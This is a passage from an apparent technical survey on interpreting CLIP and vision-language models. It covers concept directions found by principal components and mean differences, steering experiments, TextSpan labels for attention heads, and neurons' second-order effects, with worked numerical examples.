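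Even then, the component can miss. Suppose each image gives two numbers. The first is +1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't, and half the images belong to each group. The second is a nuisance, such as brightness, which varies independently of the concept with mean 0 and variance 4. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component therefore lies along the nuisance direction, which accounts for 80% of the variance. But the group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference, (2, 0), lies exactly along the concept direction.

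The largest variation in CLIP's text embeddings seems to be between broad categories. *LiteEmbed* (2026) takes the principal components of embeddings for animals, vehicles and food. The first component separates broad categories, such as a British Shorthair from an SUV. Differences between breeds, such as a Maine Coon and a Bengal cat, show up more clearly on the fourth.

One remedy is to pair each image that shows the concept with one that doesn't, and analyse the differences:

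$$d_i=h_i^{+}-h_i^{-},\qquad v_{\text{pair}}=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_i\big(v^{\top}d_i\big)^2.$$

In the example, if both images in each pair have the same brightness, every difference is (2, 0), and the first component is the concept. This formula does not centre the differences, but standard routines for principal components first subtract the mean, which would turn every difference into (0, 0) and leave nothing to analyse. Reversing the sign of each difference at random fixes this, because about half become (−2, 0) and the mean is close to zero.

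| Vectors analysed | First component | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| All images, centred | Nuisance | 80% |
| Differences between random pairs, not centred | Nuisance | 67% |
| Differences between matched pairs, not centred | Concept | 100% |
| Differences between matched pairs, centred | None | – |
| The same with random signs, centred | Concept | 100% |

Random pairs don't help because brightness, the nuisance, varies independently in the two images. Its variance in the difference doubles to 8, while the concept contributes 4. If the two images' brightness has correlation $r$, the nuisance contributes $8(1-r)$, so the concept is the first component only when $r$ is above 0.5. *Representation Engineering* reports a consistent result for language models, where components of paired differences can work better when the two inputs differ only in the concept.

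The average of the differences is (2, 0) however the images are paired. For a concept with two clear sides, the mean difference therefore has looser data requirements than the principal component. But the nuisance must be equally common in both groups. If the images with the concept were also brighter by 3 on average, the mean difference would be (2, 3), closer to brightness than to the concept. A probe could still recover the concept, because the two groups separate without error only along the concept's axis.

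Principal components are more useful when a concept takes up several dimensions, as colour probably does. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* takes differences between CLIP's text embeddings of every pair of prompts, keeps several components as "concept axes", and applies these to image features. Taking every pair adds less than it seems to. For $n$ prompts with embeddings $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

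$$\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^{\top}=n\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top},$$

so the uncentred components of all the differences are the ordinary components of the prompts. What isolates the concept is the choice of prompts. An author can write twenty sentences that differ only in the colour they mention.

Photographs are harder to control. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, which also differ in style and stroke width. It therefore builds approximate pairs. Given $n$ embeddings $e_k$ with one value of the concept and $n$ embeddings $e'_k$ with the other, it looks for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ that minimises

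$$\sum_{k}\|e_k-e'_{\pi(k)}\|.$$

In the brightness example, this would put images of similar brightness together. It relies on images with close embeddings being alike in everything but the concept. A nuisance factor that barely affects the embedding would stay unmatched, but it would also barely distort the direction.

### A gender subspace from sentences

An early use of principal components in a CLIP-like model was to remove a concept. Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Lite*, trained a ResNet-50 and a text encoder on the captioned photographs of COCO, a set of 118,000 images, with a simpler loss than CLIP's. They wanted a direction for gender, which they considered difficult and even problematic to define with example images. So they wrote pairs of sentences, such as "I am a boy." and "I am a girl.", embedded them, subtracted means and kept the leading principal components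 $v_1,\dots,v_k$ as a gender subspace. To remove gender from an image's embedding $h$, they subtracted its projection onto that subspace:

$$\hat{h}=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle h,v_j\rangle v_j.$$

Subtracting each pair's midpoint from its two sentence embeddings leaves half their difference and its negative, which has the same effect as the sign flips above. Subtracting the male mean from the male embeddings and the female mean from the female ones would instead remove the difference the method is meant to find.

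For the test, Shrivastava and colleagues searched photographs of men and photographs of women separately, using ten male and ten female sentences. They then averaged the alignment scores of the ten best matches.

| Sentences | Images of men, before → after | Images of women, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.085 → 0.069 | 0.057 → 0.067 |
| Female | 0.042 → 0.068 | 0.089 → 0.062 |

The scores became nearly equal, so directions found in text alone change how images compare with text. But the test sentences came from the same set that defined the subspace. Once an image's embedding has no component along the difference between "boy" and "girl", the two sentences must score about the same for that image. The test therefore doesn't show whether gender is gone from the edited embeddings, because a probe trained on them might still find it along another direction.

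### Steering with probes and averages

A direction can predict a concept perfectly and still be a bad way to change it. For example, one neuron's activation might be the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron's activation the same noise alone. A probe learns to subtract the second neuron from the first, which cancels the noise and classifies every image correctly. Changing the concept in the image would change only the first neuron, and the mean difference points along that neuron. Moving the activations along the probe's direction would also change the second neuron, which contains only noise.

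Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared the two kinds of direction in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. These are language models that receive an image as a sequence of vectors from a vision encoder, and none of them is CLIP. The researchers derived directions for six colours from these vectors in two ways:

- The probes learned to detect a colour in synthetic scenes with many coloured shapes. A single vector served both to weight the image tokens and to classify their weighted sum.
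- The centroids were mean differences, computed from pictures of one coloured shape in various positions, minus the overall mean.

They also made a third version by applying principal component analysis to the probe vectors, not to the activations. For the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, they assumed that colour and shape vary independently, which leaves 5 + 5 = 10 degrees of freedom. They computed the components of the 36 probe vectors, kept the first ten as the columns of $V$, and replaced each probe vector by its projection:

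$$v_{\text{PCA}}=VV^{\top}v_{\text{probe}}.$$

To turn concept A into concept B, they edited every image token $h$:

$$h'=h-(h^{\top}v_A)v_A+(h^{\top}v_A)v_B.$$

The first test used 60 real photographs, ten per colour. The researchers tried to switch the model's output from each object's colour to each of the other five, and counted how often this worked. The second test used synthetic scenes, and the researchers tried to make the model's output replace one object with another, such as a red square with a blue triangle. The output had to include the blue triangle, omit the red square, and still identify another object correctly.

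| Test | Direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| | Probe, projected | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| | Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape together | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| | Probe, projected | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| | Centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The colour probes had detected their colours in new synthetic scenes with at least 99.6% accuracy, so detection accuracy barely predicted steering success. Projecting the probe vectors onto their leading components helped in every case, presumably because it removed parts peculiar to one probe. Centroids did clearly better than the projected probes in Qwen and Gemma, but the projected probes did better in InternVL both times. Steering the shapes of objects in real photographs mostly failed, and the highest success rate for any method was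 25.8%, for centroids in Gemma.

Savietto and colleagues conclude that probes learn shortcuts that separate the training images without following the model's own structure. That is probably part of the explanation, but the probes and the centroids also came from different images. In addition, the size of each edit depends on $h^{\top}v_A$, so a direction nearly at right angles to the activations hardly changes them. Some of the probes may have failed because their edits were too small.

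Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tried a similar method on CLIP's image embeddings. Their images show ten colour words, each printed once in each of ten ink colours. When word and ink disagreed, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of images and the ink in 20%. For each concept, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all images that share it, keeping only the coordinates that respond consistently. Each ink appears equally often with each word, so subtracting one ink's average from another's should cancel out the effect of the words.

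They then subtracted the average for one concept from an embedding, added the average for another, and checked whether the result was closer to the new description than to the old one. This worked for every pair of words, but for only 36.67% of ink changes. Teker and colleagues point out that the ink vectors are shorter than the word vectors and nearly parallel to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79. Some of that similarity may only reflect what all the pictures have in common, because the overall mean was not subtracted from the averages. The ink edits also left the written word in place, and the word mostly determines how CLIP matches a picture, even to a description about ink. The edits may therefore have failed because the word outweighed them rather than because the ink directions were wrong.

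### From a direction back to neurons

If the activations come from the hidden layer of an MLP, each coordinate of $v$ belongs to one neuron. The score is then a weighted sum over neurons,

$$v^{\top}h=\sum_i v_i h_i,$$

and one can rank the neurons by the size of $v_i$. When $v$ is a principal component, these coordinates are often called loadings. Their squares add up to 1, so three neurons with loadings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 would account for 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 98% of the direction's squared length. If the largest of 4,096 loadings is 0.05, no neuron stands out.

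Any fault in the direction also affects the ranking of neurons. In the example with the noise, the probe gives the second neuron, which carries no information about the concept, as much weight as the first. Mean differences and principal components are sensitive to the scale of each neuron's activations. Suppose neuron A averages 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and rarely strays more than 0.1 from either average, while neuron B averages 12 with the concept and 10 without it, with a standard deviation of 10. The mean difference ranks B first, though A is a far better detector. Dividing each activation by its neuron's standard deviation would put A first, so the list of "concept neurons" also depends on whether activations are scaled this way.

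The ranking also depends on the basis, the set of axes used to measure the coordinates. Rotating all the activations and $v$ together changes the coordinates but leaves every dot product and every component's variance unchanged. For example, a direction of (1, 0), with all its weight on one unit, becomes (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation, with equal weight on two. The reason to prefer the original axes in an MLP's hidden layer is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No comparable reason applies in the residual stream or the joint embedding space, so a large coordinate there doesn't identify a neuron.

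For a direction in one of those spaces, it makes more sense to compare $v$ with the vector that each neuron writes, since their dot product doesn't change when the space is rotated. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* does this for combinations of a neuron and an attention head, approximating each combination by one direction in the joint space and ranking them by their similarity to a phrase. One can also score whole heads against a concept vector. *NEAT* (2025), which deals with language models, uses intervention to get from a concept vector to neurons. It averages the last layer's vectors over examples of a concept, then switches neurons off to score their importance to it.

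An obvious next step is to rank CLIP's neurons by their loadings on a concept's principal components, but searches found no paper that does this. In the closest work, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues rank units by how selective their top-activating images are, and Gandelsman and colleagues take the principal component of a single neuron's effects rather than of a concept's activations. The simplest version, pooling the images and taking the first component, could miss the concept's neurons. If the two coordinates in the brightness example were neurons, the brightness neuron would have a loading of 1 and the concept neuron 0. A component can also mix several concepts, which is why *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* rotates its components. A better version would record an MLP's hidden neurons on matched pairs and leave the differences uncentred. One would then have to ablate the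 top-ranked neurons to find out whether CLIP uses them for the concept.

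## Which attention heads carry which visual property?

A neuron's activation is a single number, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the images that raise it. An attention head writes a whole vector, and once CLIP's final projection has carried that vector into the joint embedding space, one can compare it with text directly. To get one vector per head, Gandelsman and colleagues, in their 2023 work, take the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ that make up the embedding and add them up over all tokens $i$:

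$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h}.$$

Adding the terms over layers and heads instead gives one vector per image patch. We can therefore use the same terms to trace a contribution to the embedding to both a head and a part of the image.

### The layers that write to the embedding

The ablations in the first section showed that the last four attention layers account for most of the direct effects on CLIP's embedding, and the MLPs for very little. Removing the MLPs' direct effects from the larger ViT-H/14 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than two percentage points. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore interpreted only the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14.

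The class token attends to itself as well as to the image patches, so part of each head's output comes from the class token rather than from any patch. Ablating that part made little difference, even when the MLPs were ablated too.

| Model | Points of accuracy lost without the class token's own part | Points lost without that part and all MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.85 | 2.90 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
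| ViT-H/14 | 1.06 | 1.66 |

Nearly all the information CLIP uses to classify an image therefore enters the embedding from the patches, through a few late attention layers. The early layers still matter because they compute the inputs to the late heads.

Not all vision transformers show this concentration. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) ablated layers in the opposite order, starting from the last. The accuracy of CLIP and of DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, soon dropped to zero. In four models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers. Looking only at the last four layers works for CLIP, but it would miss much of what happens in the ImageNet models.

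### TextSpan step by step

TextSpan looks for a short list of descriptions that accounts for how a head's output varies from image to image. If $c_k$ is the head's output for image $k$, $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the average output, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the embeddings of the descriptions $\mathcal T$, the aim is to maximise

$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\big\|^2.$$

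There is no formula for the best set, so Gandelsman and colleagues choose the descriptions one at a time.

1. Run $K$ images through CLIP and stack the head's outputs as the rows of a matrix $C$.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate descriptions and project each embedding into the space that the rows of $C$ span. This discards the part of a description that the head cannot write.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every head output. Choose the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
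4. Subtract the component along the chosen description from every head output and from every other description.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has $m$ entries.

In an invented example, a head's output varies along only two uncorrelated axes, with variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The pool has three descriptions.

| Description | Embedding | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
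|---|---|---|---|
| Red colour | (0.96, 0.28) | 3.76 | Already chosen |
| Crimson colour | (0.80, 0.60) | 2.92 | 0.15 |
| Round shape | (−0.28, 0.96) | 1.24 | 1.24 |

TextSpan picks "red colour" first. "Crimson colour" scores almost as high, but step 4 removes most of its embedding because that part points in the same direction as "red colour". TextSpan therefore picks "round shape" next.

Like principal component analysis, TextSpan repeatedly picks a direction of large remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. However, its directions must come from a list of texts, which gives each direction a name but can reduce the variance it explains. In the example, the first principal component, (1, 0), explains 80% of the variance, while "red colour" explains 75%.

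The names become less exact further down the list, because from the second round on, each direction is only what remains of a description after removing its overlap with earlier picks. In the example, only one direction is left in two dimensions, so the remainder of "crimson colour" points in exactly the same direction as "round shape" or exactly the opposite one. TextSpan picks the name "round shape" only because more of that embedding remains. The score in step 3 depends on the length of the remaining vector as well as the variance along it, so the algorithm only approximately maximises $V(\mathcal T)$. The dependence on length probably helps in practice, because it keeps near-duplicates off the list.

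### How much the descriptions capture

Gandelsman and colleagues described each head using sentences from a pool of 3,498 ChatGPT-written ones, such as "An image with dogs". To test these descriptions, they replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto that head's descriptions, and mean-ablated everything else in the embedding. With 60 descriptions per head, ViT-L/14 classified 72.77% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

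They describe this as reducing a 768-dimensional vector to 60 dimensions, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. Each head in ViT-L/14 writes through a matrix of rank 64, so apart from constant terms its output varies in at most about 64 dimensions. Sixty different directions cover nearly all of that space, whatever their labels. Even so, for every list length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors. A pool of 28,767 sentences about the ImageNet classes did better still with short lists, but about the same with 60 descriptions, as expected if 60 nearly fill the space. Short lists are therefore the better test of whether the descriptions suit a head.

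### What the heads seem to do

Many of the lists centre on one property. The table shows some of the top descriptions for eight heads of ViT-L/14, whose 24 layers are numbered from 0 to 23. The middle column summarises each list.

| Layer and head | Apparent property | Among the top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | Colour | Charcoal grey, sepia, red |
| 21, 11 | Geographical location | Arizona desert, Alberta, Cyprus |
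| 23, 10 | Number | Six subjects, four people, the number 10 |
| 22, 1 | Shape | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| 22, 8 | Letters | V, F, D |
| 22, 7 | Season | Winter wonderland, spring blooms, autumn leaves |
| 23, 9 | Unclear | Ornate cathedral, reptile close-up, seagull |
| 21, 6 | Unclear | Italian pizzerias, motorsport race, street fashion |

Even in the clear cases, several heads can share a property. Colours fill the lists of at least four heads: heads 0 and 9 in layer 21, and heads 10 and 11 in layer 22. These heads may specialise in different colours. The list for head 9 in layer 21 has blue, purple, pink and orange, while the list for head 11 in layer 22 has mostly greys and sepia.

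The lists can also leave it unclear what a head does. The "counting" head has some descriptions about how many people are in a photograph and others about written numbers, so it might count objects, recognise digits, or do both. One could test this by comparing its output for a picture of three apples with its output for a picture of the digit 3.

Some heads have lists of unrelated descriptions. The list for head 11 in layer 23 begins with the letters N and J, followed by "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent property, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a clear role only when their outputs are considered together. They also attribute the same five texture descriptions inconsistently, to head 12 of layer 23 in one table and to head 0 of layer 22 in another, so anyone who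 wants to use the texture head should run TextSpan again.

### Checking the labels against images

A list of phrases is easy to overinterpret, so Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the dot product of each head's output with that head's top description. The top images generally fitted the text. They also separated the head's output by patch to see which parts of an image each description came from. For example, the list for head 13 in layer 22 is full of places. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the head's strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most.

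A head can also serve as a search engine for one property. Given a picture $I$, one ranks the other pictures $I'$ by

$$\big\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\,c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\big\rangle.$$

In one example, a colour head retrieved pictures of black-and-white objects, while the counting head retrieved pictures with two objects. This comparison uses no text, so it shows that the heads themselves produce different kinds of similarity. But the evidence is a set of selected examples, with no measured success rate.

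Balasubramanian and colleagues did something similar in other vision transformers, using several components at a time. They chose components that scored high for one property and low for every other, and added up their outputs. For a picture of a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved bags made of similar glossy material. They adjusted the number of components for each picture to avoid results that were unrelated to it or similar to it in every way, so these examples look better than the results of an automatic search would.

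Researchers can also use the labels to remove unwanted information. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated location heads to make CLIP rely less on the backgrounds of bird photographs.

### From patches to segmentation

Gandelsman and colleagues turn the patch heatmaps from the first section into outlines. They first subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class names, which removes what the class names have in common, and then apply a threshold to separate the object from the background.

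They report a pixel accuracy of 75.21% and a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 54.50%, compared with an mIoU of 47.47% for the best earlier method in their comparison. mIoU divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, so a method can't score well just by labeling most of the picture as background.

That lead is less certain than it seemed. *ConceptAttention* (2025) reports the same scores for the decomposition on the same 4,276 images, but much higher scores for several older methods applied to CLIP. One of them scores 61.95%, up from 47.47% in the earlier comparison. The two comparisons may have used different CLIP models or settings. The decomposition clearly produces usable outlines, but it may never have been the best way to get them from CLIP.

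Later work on segmentation without task-specific training uses other models. *ConceptAttention* uses Flux, a diffusion transformer that generates images from text by gradually removing noise. It passes words such as "cat" and "sky" through the network alongside the picture, without letting them influence the picture, and compares the resulting word vectors with the attention layers' outputs for each patch. This gave an mIoU of 71.04% on the ImageNet pictures. On PascalVOC photographs containing several classes of object, it scored 51.39%, against 38.10% for the CLIP decomposition. *MAVISEG* (2026) also uses a text-to-image diffusion transformer without further training, and assigns every location in a picture one of the labels a user supplies.

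These methods still compare attention outputs with word vectors, but their results don't help to locate a concept in CLIP because they measure how well a different model's outputs mark an object.

### Objections to the labels

A TextSpan label depends on the images as well as the head, because the algorithm looks for variance and a head's output can only vary along a property if the images do. Suppose a head distinguishes day from night and, more weakly, indoors from outdoors. If all the photographs were taken in daylight, TextSpan would describe it as an indoor-outdoor head. If a head's list of descriptions changes a lot with a different set of images, the list reflects the images more than the head.

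The text pool has a similar influence. After seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they found, such as more colours and letters. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe those heads well, but it also makes it easier for a head to get five colours in its top five, and harder for properties with few descriptions to stand out. The extra descriptions can't create variance along colour where there is none, so the colour heads are probably real, though the apparent tidiness of their lists is weaker evidence for this.

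A single label may not be enough to describe a head. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that a component may encode several properties and that a property may need several components. In Swin and MaxViT, two larger vision transformers, they found that single components did not respond strongly to any property but could encode one together with others. CLIP's four colour heads also fit this view, even though each has a fairly clear list.

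Their alternative is to give every pair of component and property a score. They describe the property by a few examples, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", and embed these with CLIP's text encoder. If $\Pi_B$ is the projection onto the space spanned by those embeddings, $c_i$ is a component's contribution, and $z=\sum_i c_i$ is the whole image embedding, the score is

$$s_{i,B}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\Pi_B c_i,\;\Pi_B z\big)$$

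over a set of images. A component scores high if its output rises and falls with the whole embedding in the part of the space that describes patterns. One can then rank components for a property, or properties for a component, without deciding on a single label.

For models other than CLIP, they first train a linear map from each component into CLIP's space. These maps are a weak point. As a check, they compared two top-ten lists for each component of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. One list used the model's own class vectors, and the other was made after mapping the component to CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the entries matched exactly, and only 8% did when all components shared one map. Near-synonyms count as misses, but the mapping could still substantially change a component's apparent role.

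Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the scores against a second measure, which was how closely each component's similarity to the example texts followed CLIP's own. Depending on the model, the average rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.68 to 0.85 for ranking components and 0.53 to 0.72 for ranking properties. Both measures use the same component outputs and text embeddings, so their agreement is better evidence that the scores are consistent than that they are right. The scores can also reflect properties that occur together in the photographs. Forests are usually green, so a head that tracks only colour could score well for location.

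### Starting from a concept vector

If the question is where CLIP represents "butterfly", labelling all 64 late heads is a roundabout way to answer it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start with a vector $v$ for the concept and compare every head with it. They collect a set $\mathcal D$ of inputs that show the concept and score head $h$ in layer $l$ by

$$s_{l,h}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal D}\cos\big(a_{l,h}(I),v\big),$$

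where $a_{l,h}(I)$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. The heads with the highest scores form the concept's module. The vector can be a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder feature or a classifier's weights for a class, and the method needs only one run of the model per input.

Their vision experiment used a ViT-B/32 trained to classify ImageNet, not CLIP. The concepts were the class labels, and each label's vector was its row in the classifier's weight matrix. They used 200 training images per label to select three heads for each. For "tabby cat", these were in the last layers. They multiplied the output of the three heads by a factor between 1, which changes nothing, and −1, which reverses it. Accuracy on the chosen label fell to 0%, while the model largely kept its ability to recognise other classes. They suspect that the change affects similar classes more.

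This shows that a few heads can be necessary for a class, but not that they contain most of the information about it. Suppose the model gives "tabby cat" a score of 10 and the runner-up, "tiger cat", a score of 8. If the three heads supply 3 of the 10 points, removing them leaves 7, and the model picks "tiger cat". If this happened for every picture, accuracy would fall to 0% even though the rest of the model supplied 70% of the score. Reversing the heads instead of removing them would lower the score to 4.

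The selection score uses only pictures that show the concept, so a head that writes the same vector towards "tabby cat" for every picture would score highly, even though it can't tell cats from cars. Scaling that head down would still lower the accuracy for tabby cats, because the head adds a constant bonus to that class. TextSpan would ignore the head, since a constant has no variance. Subtracting each head's average output over all images before taking the cosine should fix the score, and using mean ablation afterwards should fix the accuracy test. Su and colleagues say that they don't emphasise causality and that a module may contain too many heads or too few. They also did not analyse how stable the selection is.

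*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of words for a concept and ranks heads by how much of the variance in their output those words explain. It rebuilds each head's output as closely as possible from the words' vectors alone, using a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that handles many inputs at once. The method works on language models and on the language-model part of systems that describe pictures. One could apply it to CLIP with a list of colour names, but only without TextSpan's projection step. With that step, fifty or sixty colours would span almost everything any head can write, so every head would look like a colour head.

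Their controls make the evidence more convincing. In the language model Mistral-7B, they reversed the sign of eight heads, 0.8% of the total, that they had selected for country names. This made answers to questions about countries clearly worse and affected other answers less. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method, the average score a head gives to country names, damaged both kinds of answer equally, so those heads mattered for the task but not specifically for countries. For a visual property, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that suppressing a few colour heads almost removes colour words from picture captions. Those heads may be needed to produce colour words rather than to detect colour, so the result doesn't locate colour in an image encoder.

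### Heads that read text

Written words in an image can override what the picture shows. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) search CLIP for the heads responsible, without using a concept vector or a list of descriptions. They draw random directions $u$ in the small space in which a head works before its output enters the residual stream. In ViT-L/14, this space has 64 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in the residual stream, so a random direction is much more likely to lie close to something meaningful.

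For each direction, they calculate how the head's output along $u$ would change if the head attended slightly more to a given patch:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{i,j}}=A_{i,j}\,\big(V_j-F_i\big).$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the raw attention score of token $i$ for patch $j$, $A_{i,j}$ is the resulting attention weight, $V_j$ is how much of $u$ the patch carries, and $F_i=\sum_j A_{i,j}V_j$ is the total that reaches the token. If a head gives weight 0.25 to a patch with writing, where $V$ is 4, and 0.75 to a patch of fur, where $V$ is 0, the total is 1. The writing then scores 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.75 and the fur 0.75 × (0 − 1) = −0.75, even though the head attends more to the fur.

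Liu and colleagues use pictures with text pasted into them and rank heads by how strongly these scores focus on the text. In the heads they select, they make the class token attend only to itself, so those heads pass it no information from the patches. They report that this makes CLIP more accurate on pictures with misleading text than earlier defences do, including some that require training.

Reading letters is also one of the better-supported roles for CLIP's heads, because different methods have found heads that do it. TextSpan found one in layer 22 of ViT-L/14, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that later work based on the geometry of head outputs also found them in late layers. However, cutting off a head removes everything it takes from the image, so even if CLIP then does better on images with misleading text, the head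 may do more than read.

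## What does the main direction of a neuron's effect reveal?

The images that excite a neuron show when it is active, but not how it affects CLIP's output. In a CLIP vision transformer, we learn little about this by looking at the neuron's direct effect on the final embedding or by removing the neuron and seeing what changes.

The MLPs have very little direct effect, and Gandelsman and colleagues point out that many neurons encode the same concept. Suppose fifty neurons each add 1 point to an image's score for "butterfly", which is 10 points ahead of "moth". Removing any one of them leaves "butterfly" 9 points ahead, so each neuron looks unimportant.

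In their 2024 work on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure its second-order effect, the part that passes through later attention heads.

### How a neuron's output reaches the embedding

When a neuron fires at token $i$, it adds a fixed vector $w$, scaled by its activation $p_i(I)$, to the residual stream. Each later head passes this contribution to the class token through its value-output matrix, scaled by its attention weight $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$. The projection $P$ then maps the result into the joint embedding space.

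The activations and attention weights are plain numbers, so one can collect them into a single coefficient per head:

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h s_{l',h}(I)\,u_{l',h},\qquad s_{l',h}(I)=\sum_i p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I),\qquad u_{l',h}=P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w.$$

A neuron's effect is therefore a mixture of fixed vectors, one for each later head, and the image only determines how much of each goes in. (The full calculation also includes the normalisation steps before each attention layer and before the projection. These mostly rescale the vectors and add constants.)

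Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on one patch and 1 on another, and two later heads, A and B, convert each unit of activation into (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) respectively. If head A gives the patches attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.6, their coefficients are 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1 and 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8. The neuron's effect is then 1.1 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.58, 0.64). Doubling the activations would double the length of this vector but keep its direction. The direction would change if a change in attention altered the proportions in which the two heads contribute.

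The example also shows why a large activation doesn't always mean a large effect. If neither head attended to the two patches, the neuron would add nothing to the embedding along this route, however strongly it fired. Shi and colleagues, who object to judging neurons by the size of their activations, describe the second-order method as output-based but limited to CLIP. The method does need an output space shared by images and text, at least to name what a neuron does.

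### Which layers and which images

The main experiments use OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Gandelsman and colleagues took one layer at a time and replaced the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, counting from 0. These layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, 9 to 11, as one would expect if the heads in those attention layers pass on the neurons' output. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller, and the effects were spread over more layers.

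For each neuron, they then ablated the effect on some images and kept it on the others. Ablating it on only the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy a lot, while ablating it on the remaining images changed accuracy little. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The same pattern held on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes.

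ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 2% of its images is as many as 20 classes contain. A neuron that responded to a single class would be much more selective, since it would respond to only 0.1% of the images.

The sparse effects can also be used to describe a single image. The researchers took the neurons in layer 9 whose effect on an image exceeded the 98th percentile, and combined the words that describe those neurons. The words fitted the objects and locations in the example images. Between 29 and 59 neurons passed the cutoff per image, but this count is not separate evidence of sparsity, because if each neuron passes the cutoff on 2% of images, the average image will have about 61 such neurons in any network. More surprisingly, the top word for each image came from only one or two neurons, although many neurons are supposed to share each concept. Neurons that share a concept may be described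 by different words, such as "boat" and "sailing".

### One direction per neuron

The next step replaces a neuron's many effects with one direction. Gandelsman and colleagues take the neuron's largest second-order effects, one vector per image, and compute their first principal component $r_n$. They then approximate the effect on every image, large or small, by

$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n,$$

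where $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect and $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image. They define $x_n(I)$ as the norm of the effect's projection onto $r_n$. Taken literally, that can't be right, because a norm is never negative and $b_n$ already includes part of the projection. The formula works if $x_n(I)=r_n^{\top}(\phi_n(I)-b_n)$.

The main direction also depends on which average is subtracted from the effects. Suppose half of a neuron's largest effects are (5, 1), from pictures of boats, and the other half are (5, −1), from pictures of cars. They share the direction (1, 0), which accounts for 96% of their squared length. Subtracting the average of these selected effects, (5, 0), would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component would be the difference between boats and cars. Subtracting the average over all images instead would preserve what the neuron adds to both, because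 the few large effects barely change that average.

Replacing every neuron's effects in any one layer with this approximation caused a negligible drop in accuracy. But in layer 9, the first component explains only 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effects. That is still far more than the 4% or so it would explain if the effects varied equally in 24 dimensions, the maximum possible because 24 heads follow layer 9. For the indirect effects, the first component explains 11.0% of the variance.

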